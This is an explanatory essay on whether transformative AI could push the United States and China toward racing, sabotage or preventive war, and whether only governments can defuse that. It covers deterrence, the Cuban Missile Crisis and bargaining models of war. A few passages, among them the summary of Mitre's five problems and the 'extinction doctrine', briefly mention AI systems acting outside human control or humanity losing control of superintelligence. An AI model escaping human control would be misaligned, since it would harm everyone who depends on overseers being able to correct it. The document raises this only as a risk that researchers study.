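# Transformative AI, great-power tension, and whether only governments can defuse it

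## The argument step by step, and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes economic and military power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some strategists and AI researchers expect its arrival, or even the belief that it is about to arrive, to put the great powers, especially the United States and China, under extreme strain. Some of them also think that only governments could end that strain safely, and that the private companies now building the most advanced AI could not do so alone, however responsibly they behaved.

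If the argument is right, a company could build a perfectly well-behaved system and still help cause a war, because the danger would come from a rival government's fear of what the system's owner will do with it. If the argument is wrong, governments may take over a civilian technology, and perhaps turn it into a weapons programme, in response to a threat that was always small.

The argument has five numbered premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

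1. AI may become transformative, militarily as well as economically.
2. States will expect whichever of them leads in AI to gain a dangerous advantage over the rest.
3. That expectation puts pressure on states to race, to sabotage a rival's work or to attack.
4. The ways out require powers that only states hold.
5. Private developers therefore cannot resolve the situation on their own.

Premise (1) is a hedged forecast. People who make it usually have in mind either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Both terms describe what a system can do, whereas "transformative" describes what happens to the world, so a country might have AGI for years before its factories and armed forces changed much. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence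 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AGI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution or more. They draw partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose estimates gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which slows everything down.

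Premise (2) is about what governments believe. The advantage they might fear is called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. In the usual account, a state would gain this lead through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning as follows. Once AI did most of the research, human researchers would no longer limit the pace. Each country's progress would then depend on how good its AI already was, so a small lead would widen until nobody could close it.

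Experts disagree about whether such a lead could disarm a nuclear power. The leading state would have to overcome its adversary's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Some analysts worry that AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even ones planned by a superintelligence. Premise (2) could still hold if Fearon is right, because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, unjustified fears of a first strike can also make states quick to attack. Conversely, officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will feel no pressure from it, even if the danger is real. Rendall and colleagues count this complacency among the reasons to doubt that a war is coming.

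The pressures in premise (3) differ in how much violence they involve, and racing involves none. Sabotage might mean a cyberattack on a rival's computers, and some strategists want to use that threat as the basis for a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The most serious possibility is a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects its rival to be much stronger later. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, but they think the risk would rise if one side could see that the other had an intelligence explosion under way.

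### "Super Intelligence" and superintelligence

The vocabulary of American government documents on this subject can be confusing. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Donald Trump issued on 29 September, tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", but the new term covers exactly what the old one did. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of objectives set by humans. That definition would seem to include even software that recommends films.

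The technology industry normally writes "superintelligence" as one lowercase word and uses it to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The White House has launched a competition for children to explore "super intelligence", and in early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, but they meant different things by the term. Federal agencies do not use the new term consistently. Giella found both "Super Intelligence" and "AI" on the State Department's page for Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using the old name.

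### An off-ramp: Cuba and Turkey, 1962

The "ways out" in premise (4) are often called off-ramps, which are steps that let rival states leave the path to confrontation without giving up their security. One well-documented example comes from the Cold War.

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval "quarantine" on the island while the armed forces prepared a strike. According to the U.S. State Department's history *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote on 26 October offering, in substance, to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A second message the next day also demanded that the Americans remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy ignored the second message and accepted the terms of the first. That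 night the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, secretly met the Soviet ambassador and indicated that the Jupiters would leave Turkey soon, provided this was not part of the public settlement. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal from Cuba on 28 October, and the United States had removed the Jupiters by the end of April 1963.

According to the State Department's historians, Robert Kennedy described the removal of the Jupiter missiles as something the United States was planning anyway. Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, call it a secret deal. Only nine American officials knew of it, and the survivors did not fully acknowledge it until 1989. Removing the missiles took months of diplomacy, because Italy and Turkey had signed agreements to host them and Washington could not override two allies. Turkey's defence minister complained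 of being left in "aloneness". The United States kept its allies protected by replacing the Jupiters, which were obsolete and easy to hit, with Polaris missiles on submarines in the Mediterranean. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba with a promise that the island would be left alone.

The governments traded a pledge not to invade, the removal of missiles from allied soil and the end of a naval quarantine, and no company could have offered any of these. John Scali, a private citizen and ABC News correspondent, brought the White House an early version of the offer, which a Soviet agent had passed on. Premise (4) leaves private parties roughly the role Scali had, which was to relay a promise he had no power to make.

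The comparison is weakest on verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Aircraft could photograph the Cuban missile sites, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what a system can do are often wrong. A government can also ship a missile home, but its engineers cannot unlearn a training method.

### Who builds the most advanced AI

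In 1962 the governments that bargained also owned the weapons, whereas with AI, governments have the authority to bargain but companies own the technology. Most of the leading frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are private American firms. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. Chinese firms are behind them, and China had about 15% of the world's computing-cluster performance in May 2025, compared with 75% for the United States. Public money drove the breakthroughs in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. In AI, the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment passed $109 billion in 2024.

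This complicates premise (5) for everybody. The officials who could sign an agreement understand the technology less well than its builders, who cannot sign one. Even the US government depends in part on developers' cooperation to see new models. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Relations can also turn hostile. After a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while still using its model Claude to support operations in Iran. Segal concludes that nobody has yet settled whether the firms or the state should govern AI, but has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command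 in China, even where its interests and those of the companies diverge. If so, Beijing could bind its developers to an agreement more easily than Washington could.

Segal also raises the possibility that a company that reached superintelligence might be able to launch cyberattacks or devise new weapons on its own. Premise (4)'s claim that only states hold the relevant powers is therefore about the present and could become false. But even a company able to threaten a government would have no authority to promise another country that the government will keep the peace. Premise (4) therefore seems more secure about the authority to make such promises than about coercive power.

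### Why a single national project does not follow

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from these premises, that AI development must be centralised. Centralisation means that a single project trains the most advanced AI in a country or bloc. Regulating several developers, however strictly, does not count as centralisation.

That does not follow from (1) to (5). The premises concern who must make and enforce certain promises, and a government can make promises about work it does not do itself. For example, it could agree with a rival to limit the training of the largest models, then impose that limit whether there are five companies or one. The proposals that Rendall and colleagues survey include a worldwide moratorium on frontier development, an international regulator, joint research on safety and a preference for technologies that favour defenders. All of these call for governments to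 act, at least in part, but none requires a single developer. Only one family of proposals does: an international monopoly on advanced AI research, modelled on the American plans of 1946 for atomic energy.

A country could also centralise without defusing the tension. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Such a project would put the government in charge and still give China good reason for alarm. An advocate needs a further premise to get from the five premises to centralisation, perhaps that a government cannot control several firms tightly enough, or that a rival could inspect one site more easily than many. These are claims about administration and security, and a person can reject them while accepting (1) to (5).

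### Where the idea came from, and who disputes it

Much of the reasoning had already appeared in 2014 in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Rendall and colleagues cite Bostrom for the idea that the first state or group to reach superintelligence might take over the world, and for the historical point that states have fought preventive wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. At the time, mostly philosophers and a small group of AI researchers discussed the subject.

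In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and suggested that a lead of only months could be decisive. He wanted the United States to gain that lead through a government project, then offer China a deal from a position of strength. In 2025 the discussion shifted to the language of defence planning. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has long studied nuclear strategy, published papers on the security problems of AGI and the risk of preventive attack.

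Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion about advanced AI into three doctrines. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over all others. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, whoever builds it. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without allowing any one state to prevail over the rest.

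People also disagree about what to do, and their positions do not match the doctrines neatly. Aschenbrenner favours winning first and negotiating afterwards. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to deter one another from trying to win. Rendall and colleagues think China has not clearly joined a race, and they want both countries to avoid one. Fearon doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence. Segal would leave development to several private firms, under rules that support innovation, and have Washington build strong relations with them.

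## How AI could change the balance of military and economic power

Premise (1) is true only if more capable software gives one state power it can use against another. Writers on the subject usually describe four ways this could happen: cyber operations, new weapons, the weakening of nuclear deterrence, and faster economic growth. These work at very different speeds. A cyberattack can take effect within minutes, while a country that starts to grow faster may need a decade before its armed forces are much bigger than its rival's.

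*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, lists five problems that AGI might cause. The RAND Corporation has used the list since. A state might suddenly obtain a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a large advantage. AGI might alter the balance of power more broadly by changing what makes an army or an economy strong. Non-experts might learn from it how to make dangerous weapons. AI systems might start acting outside human control. The pursuit of AGI might itself cause instability, because governments would act on what they believed their rivals were about to achieve.

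Two of the items, wonder weapons and the broader shift in power, bear on premise (1). In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon thinks neither is likely enough to justify an intense arms race or a pre-emptive attack. Fearon would prefer that governments worry about what terrorists and other small groups could do with AI's help.

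### Cyber operations

Large programs contain mistakes, and some let outsiders read, alter or shut down a system. Finding and exploiting them takes skilled labour. If AI supplies that labour, a state can attack more systems at once, and perhaps faster than its adversary's engineers can repair them. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. In the extreme case, a state with such a model might completely disable its enemy's ability to retaliate in cyberspace.

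AI's hacking ability jumped in 2026. In April, Anthropic cited a leap in this ability when it limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real improvement in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The difference matters militarily because an adversary can patch a flaw it knows about, so a state that could reliably discover flaws nobody else knew of would have a much more dangerous tool.

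Defenders can use the same models, and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Fearon adds that if two rival states can break into each other's systems, commanders on both sides will lose confidence that any complicated operation will work, which might make them a little slower to start a war. A one-sided advantage would be worse. A state that could clear intruders out of its own networks while disrupting its enemy's communications and sensors might win conventional battles it would otherwise lose. But disrupted communications recover, so an attacker that wanted a lasting result would have to follow up with conventional force or bring down the other government.

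### New weapons and faster research

AI could also shorten the research that leads to new weapons. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes what would happen if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Each decade would then bring a century of progress at the old pace. Before the United States first deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

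The tenfold speed-up is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI has made discoveries in mathematics and physics. But a weapon also needs experiments, test ranges and production lines. To take Fearon's example, even if an AI had brilliant ideas about drone swarms, an army would have to make thousands of small decisions about how to use the drones, and different parts of the organisation would want different things.

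For this reason, several specialists think that adopting AI well will matter more than inventing it first. Mitre draws that lesson from the history of military innovation. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Early adopters can still gain an advantage. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russian advances.

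The 2026 war on Iran is the largest recent example of military AI adoption. Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. The campaign is good evidence that AI can help an air force attack quickly, but much weaker evidence that it helps choose the right targets. Because Iran had no nuclear weapons, we can learn little from the campaign about a war with China or Russia.

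### Finding nuclear weapons and stopping missiles

Nuclear weapons limit how far the other routes could shift the balance of power. A state that can still destroy its attacker's cities after suffering a first strike can respond to demands it finds intolerable by threatening retaliation, even if it is far behind in everything else.

In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might remove a country's ability to retaliate. An attacker could destroy all the victim's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim managed to launch.

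Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, the search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help by detecting faint traces in data from thousands of sensors. But the defender can deploy decoys and jam signals, and an attacker that missed one submarine could face as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites an analysis in which Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

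Mobile launchers, the large trucks on which Russia and China carry some of their missiles, look more exposed. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at recognising patterns in large amounts of data. It could greatly shrink the area an attacker had to search and bomb. But the countermeasures are cheap and don't require advanced AI. A country can hang netting over its roads, build dummy launchers or make the real ones drive faster.

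One problem for missile defence is that decoys cost less than interceptors. A land-based missile takes under half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and the defence must track it, tell it apart from the decoys and hit it in that time. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. AI could make it easier to tell missiles from decoys and perhaps improve the interceptors, but new defences would take years to build, and the countries they were meant to stop would see them being built.

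Winter-Levy is least certain about command networks, because outsiders cannot judge how vulnerable they are to AI-assisted hacking. A successful intrusion could delay retaliation while the attacker hunted for submarines and launchers, but it might not prevent it altogether. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may order the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch automatically if its leadership was gone.

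So far the test has been whether an attacker could destroy an enemy's entire arsenal, which some strategists think is too strict. Suppose AI let the United States destroy 90% of an enemy's arsenal. Most academic theorists would say this changes little, because the surviving 10% could still devastate the country. But American policy has long aimed at damage limitation, on the view that losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two. If that is right, AI could make American threats more credible even if a first strike never became safe. How much damage a government would accept is a political judgement that could vary with the leader and the crisis.

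### Faster economic growth

A country with better AI might become much richer. For example, if two economies start at equal size, one might grow at 20% a year because of AI while the other continues at 3%.

| Years | Faster economy | Slower economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 173 | 109 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 249 | 116 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 619 | 134 | 4.6 |

The last ratio is (1.20 ÷ 1.03)¹⁰, or about 4.6. Military strength would lag behind this ratio because armed forces use equipment they bought over many years. If both countries spend the same constant share of output on defence, the faster one's budget in the tenth year is 4.6 times its rival's, but its total spending over the ten years is only about 2.6 times as large.

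The gap also depends on how long the slower country takes to get the technology. If that country gets it three years late and then also grows at 20%, the leader's economy stays about 58% larger. That is a big advantage, but much smaller than a 4.6-fold one.

No large economy has sustained close to 20% annual growth for a decade. In the example, output rises more than sixfold. If the workforce stays the same size and each unit of output still requires the same mix of tasks, machines must take over roughly five-sixths of the work that people do now. Much of that work is physical, so the country would need robots as well as software, and the electricity, minerals and factories to make and run them. Rendall and colleagues similarly say that growth could speed up along with technology, provided AI overcame limits on physical resources.

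Some economic models produce growth this fast. Pruet and colleagues cite one from Epoch AI in which AI doubles world productivity in three years, or about 26% growth a year. The model assumes that AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the biggest so far, and that productivity rises well before AI can do every task. If either assumption is badly wrong, the doubling could take much longer.

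The institutional obstacles may be harder to overcome than the physical ones. Building power stations and reorganising industries requires the consent of people who disagree about who should pay and often have reasons to conceal what they know or want. Fearon thinks no amount of intelligence can remove this difficulty. By Arrow's theorem, for example, no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, so even a superintelligence could not find one that does.

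Wealth also gives a country less leverage over a nuclear-armed state than one might expect. Winter-Levy puts the combined American and South Korean economies at about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, and the American economy at about fifteen times Russia's. The United States still struggles to make either country do anything it strongly opposes. A 4.6-fold economic advantage over China looks modest by comparison, unless the richer country could use its wealth to overcome the poorer one's nuclear forces.

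### Whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible

According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a forthcoming paper by Coates concludes that even sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, which would require a set of demanding technical conditions to hold at the same time.

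If a plan depends on 100 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of success, the whole plan works only about 37% of the time. A disarming strike would have thousands of steps. The attacker could not rehearse it against the real targets, and a rehearsal might look like the start of a war. Fearon therefore doubts that AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. Lalwani says that if an adviser told a president that the system had located every Chinese warhead, the president would still have to decide whether to believe it.

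Fearon's other objection is that defenders have some countermeasures that do not depend on outthinking the attacker. If a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in private, a superintelligence cannot know the choice until the order goes out. If missile defences became perfect, states could deliver nuclear weapons by other means, such as undersea drones. Fearon accepts that an AI that could control people's minds would change everything, but points out that nuclear strategy might then be among the lesser problems.

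Fearon also explains why being stronger would not settle a conflict. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side in a war between major powers could win even if it cared less about the outcome. With nuclear weapons, states compete by accepting greater risks of escalation, so a weaker state can win if it cares more, as it probably would when its own survival was at stake.

Pimpale thinks this reasoning treats something expensive as if it were impossible. A defender may always have some countermeasure, but it has to be able to afford it. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender then has to spend ten times as much as the attacker, which is one reason deterrence has lasted. Now suppose AI automates the design, engineering and paperwork of the leading state's arms industry, so that an interceptor costs $100,000 while the rival's missiles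 still cost $1 million. Each extra missile would then cost the rival ten times what the leading state spends to stop it.

This is the best reply to Fearon, although its numbers are weaker than its logic. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The example needs a hundredfold cut, and a tenfold cut would only bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Pimpale's evidence from two American rocket companies also suggests a smaller saving. Research accounted for 28% to 48% of their spending and administration for a little over a fifth, so if AI made both free, total costs would fall by between half and two-thirds. A tenfold cut would also require large savings on materials, welding and launch operations. Pimpale expects some of these savings, because the price of a specialised part often comes mostly from designing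 and testing it, and expects military products to have even more paperwork to automate.

The argument also holds only if the weaker state's costs stay high during the years the stronger one would take to build thousands of satellites and interceptors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the gap would stay that wide. In their view, very advanced AI might give a state a decisive advantage over rivals that had only today's systems, but perhaps not over rivals whose AI was only slightly behind. They think a decisive advantage would require a lead that was both very large and very sudden.

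Even a state with such a lead might not use it. For some years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. It later lost to much weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan. These cases suggest that technical superiority does not guarantee political control, though they do not prove that a superintelligent arsenal would be useless.

Permanent dominance over China or Russia looks unlikely on this evidence. A temporary or partial advantage is more plausible and could be enough to frighten a rival.

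### How states might respond to a threat that may not exist

Governments cannot wait for scholars to agree about what AI can do, and, as premise (2) allows, they may react to a danger that is not real. Patell and Guest share this worry, as does Karl Mueller in another chapter of the RAND volume. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz extends the point to nuclear forces, arguing that what governments believe about technological progress affects how much risk they will take in adding AI to those forces.

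Russia has already reacted to a shield that its rival did not have. Its worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. The American defences were nowhere near good enough to block Russia's full arsenal, and still are not.

Measures that protect a deterrent can also make an accident more likely. Winter-Levy mentions driving launchers faster and giving lower-ranking officers the authority to fire. The countermeasures in Fearon's argument could therefore make a disarming strike impossible and still leave both countries in more danger than before. Fearon concedes that an arms race to restore deterrence would carry its own risks.

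A government might also feel threatened by a foreign frontier developer's work, even if the work has no military purpose and the developer keeps its distance from its own country's military. The Google subsidiary DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Afterward, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote.

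Fear could also lead to caution. Winter-Levy observes that leaders know what nuclear war would look like but find it much harder to picture a world where a rival has won the AI race. Many would probably choose that vaguer danger over nuclear war. But that preference could weaken if the rival's lead became obvious. The usual theory of why a coming shift in power can cause war starts from that possibility.

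### The gap between the United States and China

According to Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many test results, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, problems with chips and an American crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

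Other measures make the two countries look much closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7%. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% and called it the lowest on record, which suggests that the two reports used slightly different measures. A gap of a few per cent is compatible with a lag of several months, since two models may score similarly on a test even though one came out half a year earlier.

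The gap also varies by task. On 3 December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October Epoch AI had estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity gap is probably the better guide to military power, at least in the short run.

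None of these figures shows what the gap would be if American policy changed. As tilmanr and Schaeffer explain in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), some Chinese capability comes from domestic talent, data and chips, and some comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The part that comes from the United States might shrink if the Americans slowed down or guarded their models better, but the number of months doesn't measure how large that part is.

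### How long a lead would have to last

Winter-Levy suggests comparing how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened state can adapt. If the advantage comes first, the period before the state adapts is dangerous. Something like this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The US Navy became fairly good at tracking them, though never good enough for a first strike that would destroy the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, and the Soviet Union took some time to respond.

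In cyber operations, a lead of a few months could matter because an attacker may do damage before the defender repairs its systems. With new weapons, the lead would usually need to be years long. For economic growth, a seven-month lead is very small. In the example above, if the slower economy switched to 20% growth seven months after the faster one, it would end up only about 9% behind.

It also matters whether other countries can see the lead. A country that filled the ocean with sensors or put thousands of interceptors into orbit would give its rivals years of warning. But if AI suddenly became much better at interpreting images and signals that a government already collected, other states might not know. A secret advantage like this could do the most damage to nuclear stability in a short time. But it might be hard to keep secret, since Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could learn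 to work out other countries' secrets from public information.

The strongest reason to think months could be decisive is still an intelligence explosion, which would widen the leading country's advantage. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, IAPS, an AI policy think tank, describes how that country might use its better systems to interfere with its rival's AI projects, then build an economic and industrial advantage, and finally a military one. IAPS sees room for chips and algorithms to improve by many orders of magnitude, so the process could go a long way before it reached physical limits.

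Pruet and colleagues explain why an advantage might also arrive abruptly when AI improves smoothly. Some military situations contain traps, in which an attractive move turns out badly only several steps later. Looking one step further ahead can be enough to avoid a trap, so a small improvement in planning could produce a large difference in results. If capabilities and their effects both grow gradually, however, the weaker side has time to respond and much less reason to panic.

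If research sped up tenfold, as in the submarine example, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace, enough to produce designs the other side had never seen. The leading state would still have to build them, and nobody has shown that shipyards and defence ministries could also work ten times faster.

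## Why a coming shift in power can lead to war

A state that expects its rival to turn an AI lead into military strength has limited time to respond, and one possible response is to attack. This is puzzling at first, because war leaves less to divide. Suppose two equally strong states both want territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. Each can expect 40 from fighting (half of 100, minus 10), so both would do better with any division that gave each more than 40. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that such bargains exist under very broad conditions. Fearon argued that rational governments may still fail to reach one because they have private information they cannot credibly share, or because they cannot trust each other to keep the bargain.

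Private information helped cause the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Fearon describes how Russian leaders felt almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But telling the Russians this might have revealed Japan's plans, and they would have had no reason to believe it.

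AI could easily produce similar disagreements. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that satellite images show roughly how much capacity a data centre has, but not what algorithms it runs. Governments can also misread each other's signals. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

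Better information would not always prevent a war, however. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became more confident that it faced an enemy it was unwilling to satisfy. Britain fought because of what it had learned. Similarly, a government that learned exactly how far ahead its rival's AI was might become more willing to attack.

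### The commitment problem

If the United States were about to gain a large military advantage from AI, it might offer China concessions now and promise not to exploit its strength later. China would prefer this deal to a war, but no court could hold the United States to its promise, and in a few years the United States might be able to break it with few consequences. This is a commitment problem, in which a state that is about to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states know that the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The problem can arise even if neither state is warlike or mistaken about the other.

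Powell works out when the problem leads to war. In a simplified version of the model, two states divide something worth 1 every year. The declining state can start a war now that permanently decides who gets all of it. That state wins with probability p, and the war reduces each side's payoff by c. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, measures how much a state values next year's benefits compared with this year's. The whole stream of benefits is then worth 1/(1 − δ), and war is worth p/(1 − δ) − c to the declining state.

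If the declining state waits, the most it can get this year is the full 1. From next year its chance of winning falls to p′. The rising state could then get (1 − p′)/(1 − δ) − c by fighting, so it will not settle for less, and that leaves at most p′/(1 − δ) + c for the declining state. War is therefore the better choice when

p/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[p′/(1 − δ) + c]

Suppose δ is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10, and the declining state has an even chance of winning a war today (p = 0.5).

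| Chance of winning after the shift (p′) | Cost of war to each side (c) | Value of war now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4 | 2.35 | War |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0 | 5.95 | Peace |
| 0.40 | 1 | 4 | 5.50 | Peace |

If war would do the declining state damage equal to one year's worth of benefits, it attacks only when it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 23%. If it expects that chance to fall to 5%, it attacks only when the damage would be less than about 1.9 years' worth of benefits.

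Powell argues that bargaining fails when one state's power grows by more in a single period than the two states together would save by not fighting. When c is 1, they save 2. The rising state could get 4 by fighting today. If p′ is 0.05, it could get 8.5 by fighting next year, which is worth 7.65 today. Its power has therefore grown by 3.65, which is more than 2, and no promise it can credibly make will cover the difference.

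The speed of the shift is crucial. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 50% to 5% in equal steps over ten years, the growth in any one year would be far below 2, and the rising state could keep the peace with concessions each year. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. Even in the earlier example of 20% growth against 3%, the faster economy gains only about 17% on the slower one in a year. Economic growth alone therefore seems unlikely to create the problem, but a sudden military breakthrough could. So could an intelligence explosion, if the leading state could quickly turn it into weapons.

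### What the model leaves out

In the model, the declining state knows exactly what its chance of winning will be, but a real government would have to guess. Suppose it thinks AI will either cut its chance of winning to 5% or leave it at 50%. If war costs 1, the government should attack only if it is more than about 59% sure that its chance will fall to 5%.

Patell and Guest list three things an American adversary might doubt: that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. A government that thought each of these 80% likely, given the ones before it, would be only about 51% sure that all three were true. It might also expect to catch up later, which would give it another reason to wait rather than attack.

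The model also assumes that a war settles everything, which a strike on data centres would not do. The country under attack would still have its engineers and could rebuild, perhaps in secret, so a few years later the attacker might face the same choice against a more hostile rival. To permanently prevent rebuilding, the attacker would have to conquer the other country or keep attacking it.

States can sometimes bargain over the shift in power itself, for example by agreeing to limit the computing power used to train AI. Powell discusses an earlier model by Fearon in which each concession makes the other side a little stronger and so leads to further demands. In this model, the weakening state never fights as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. It may fight if a small concession would cause a large change, such as giving up a mountain pass that protects everything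 behind it. With AI, the equivalent might be the point at which AI can do most of its own research. If nobody knows where that point is, even a modest concession could look dangerous.

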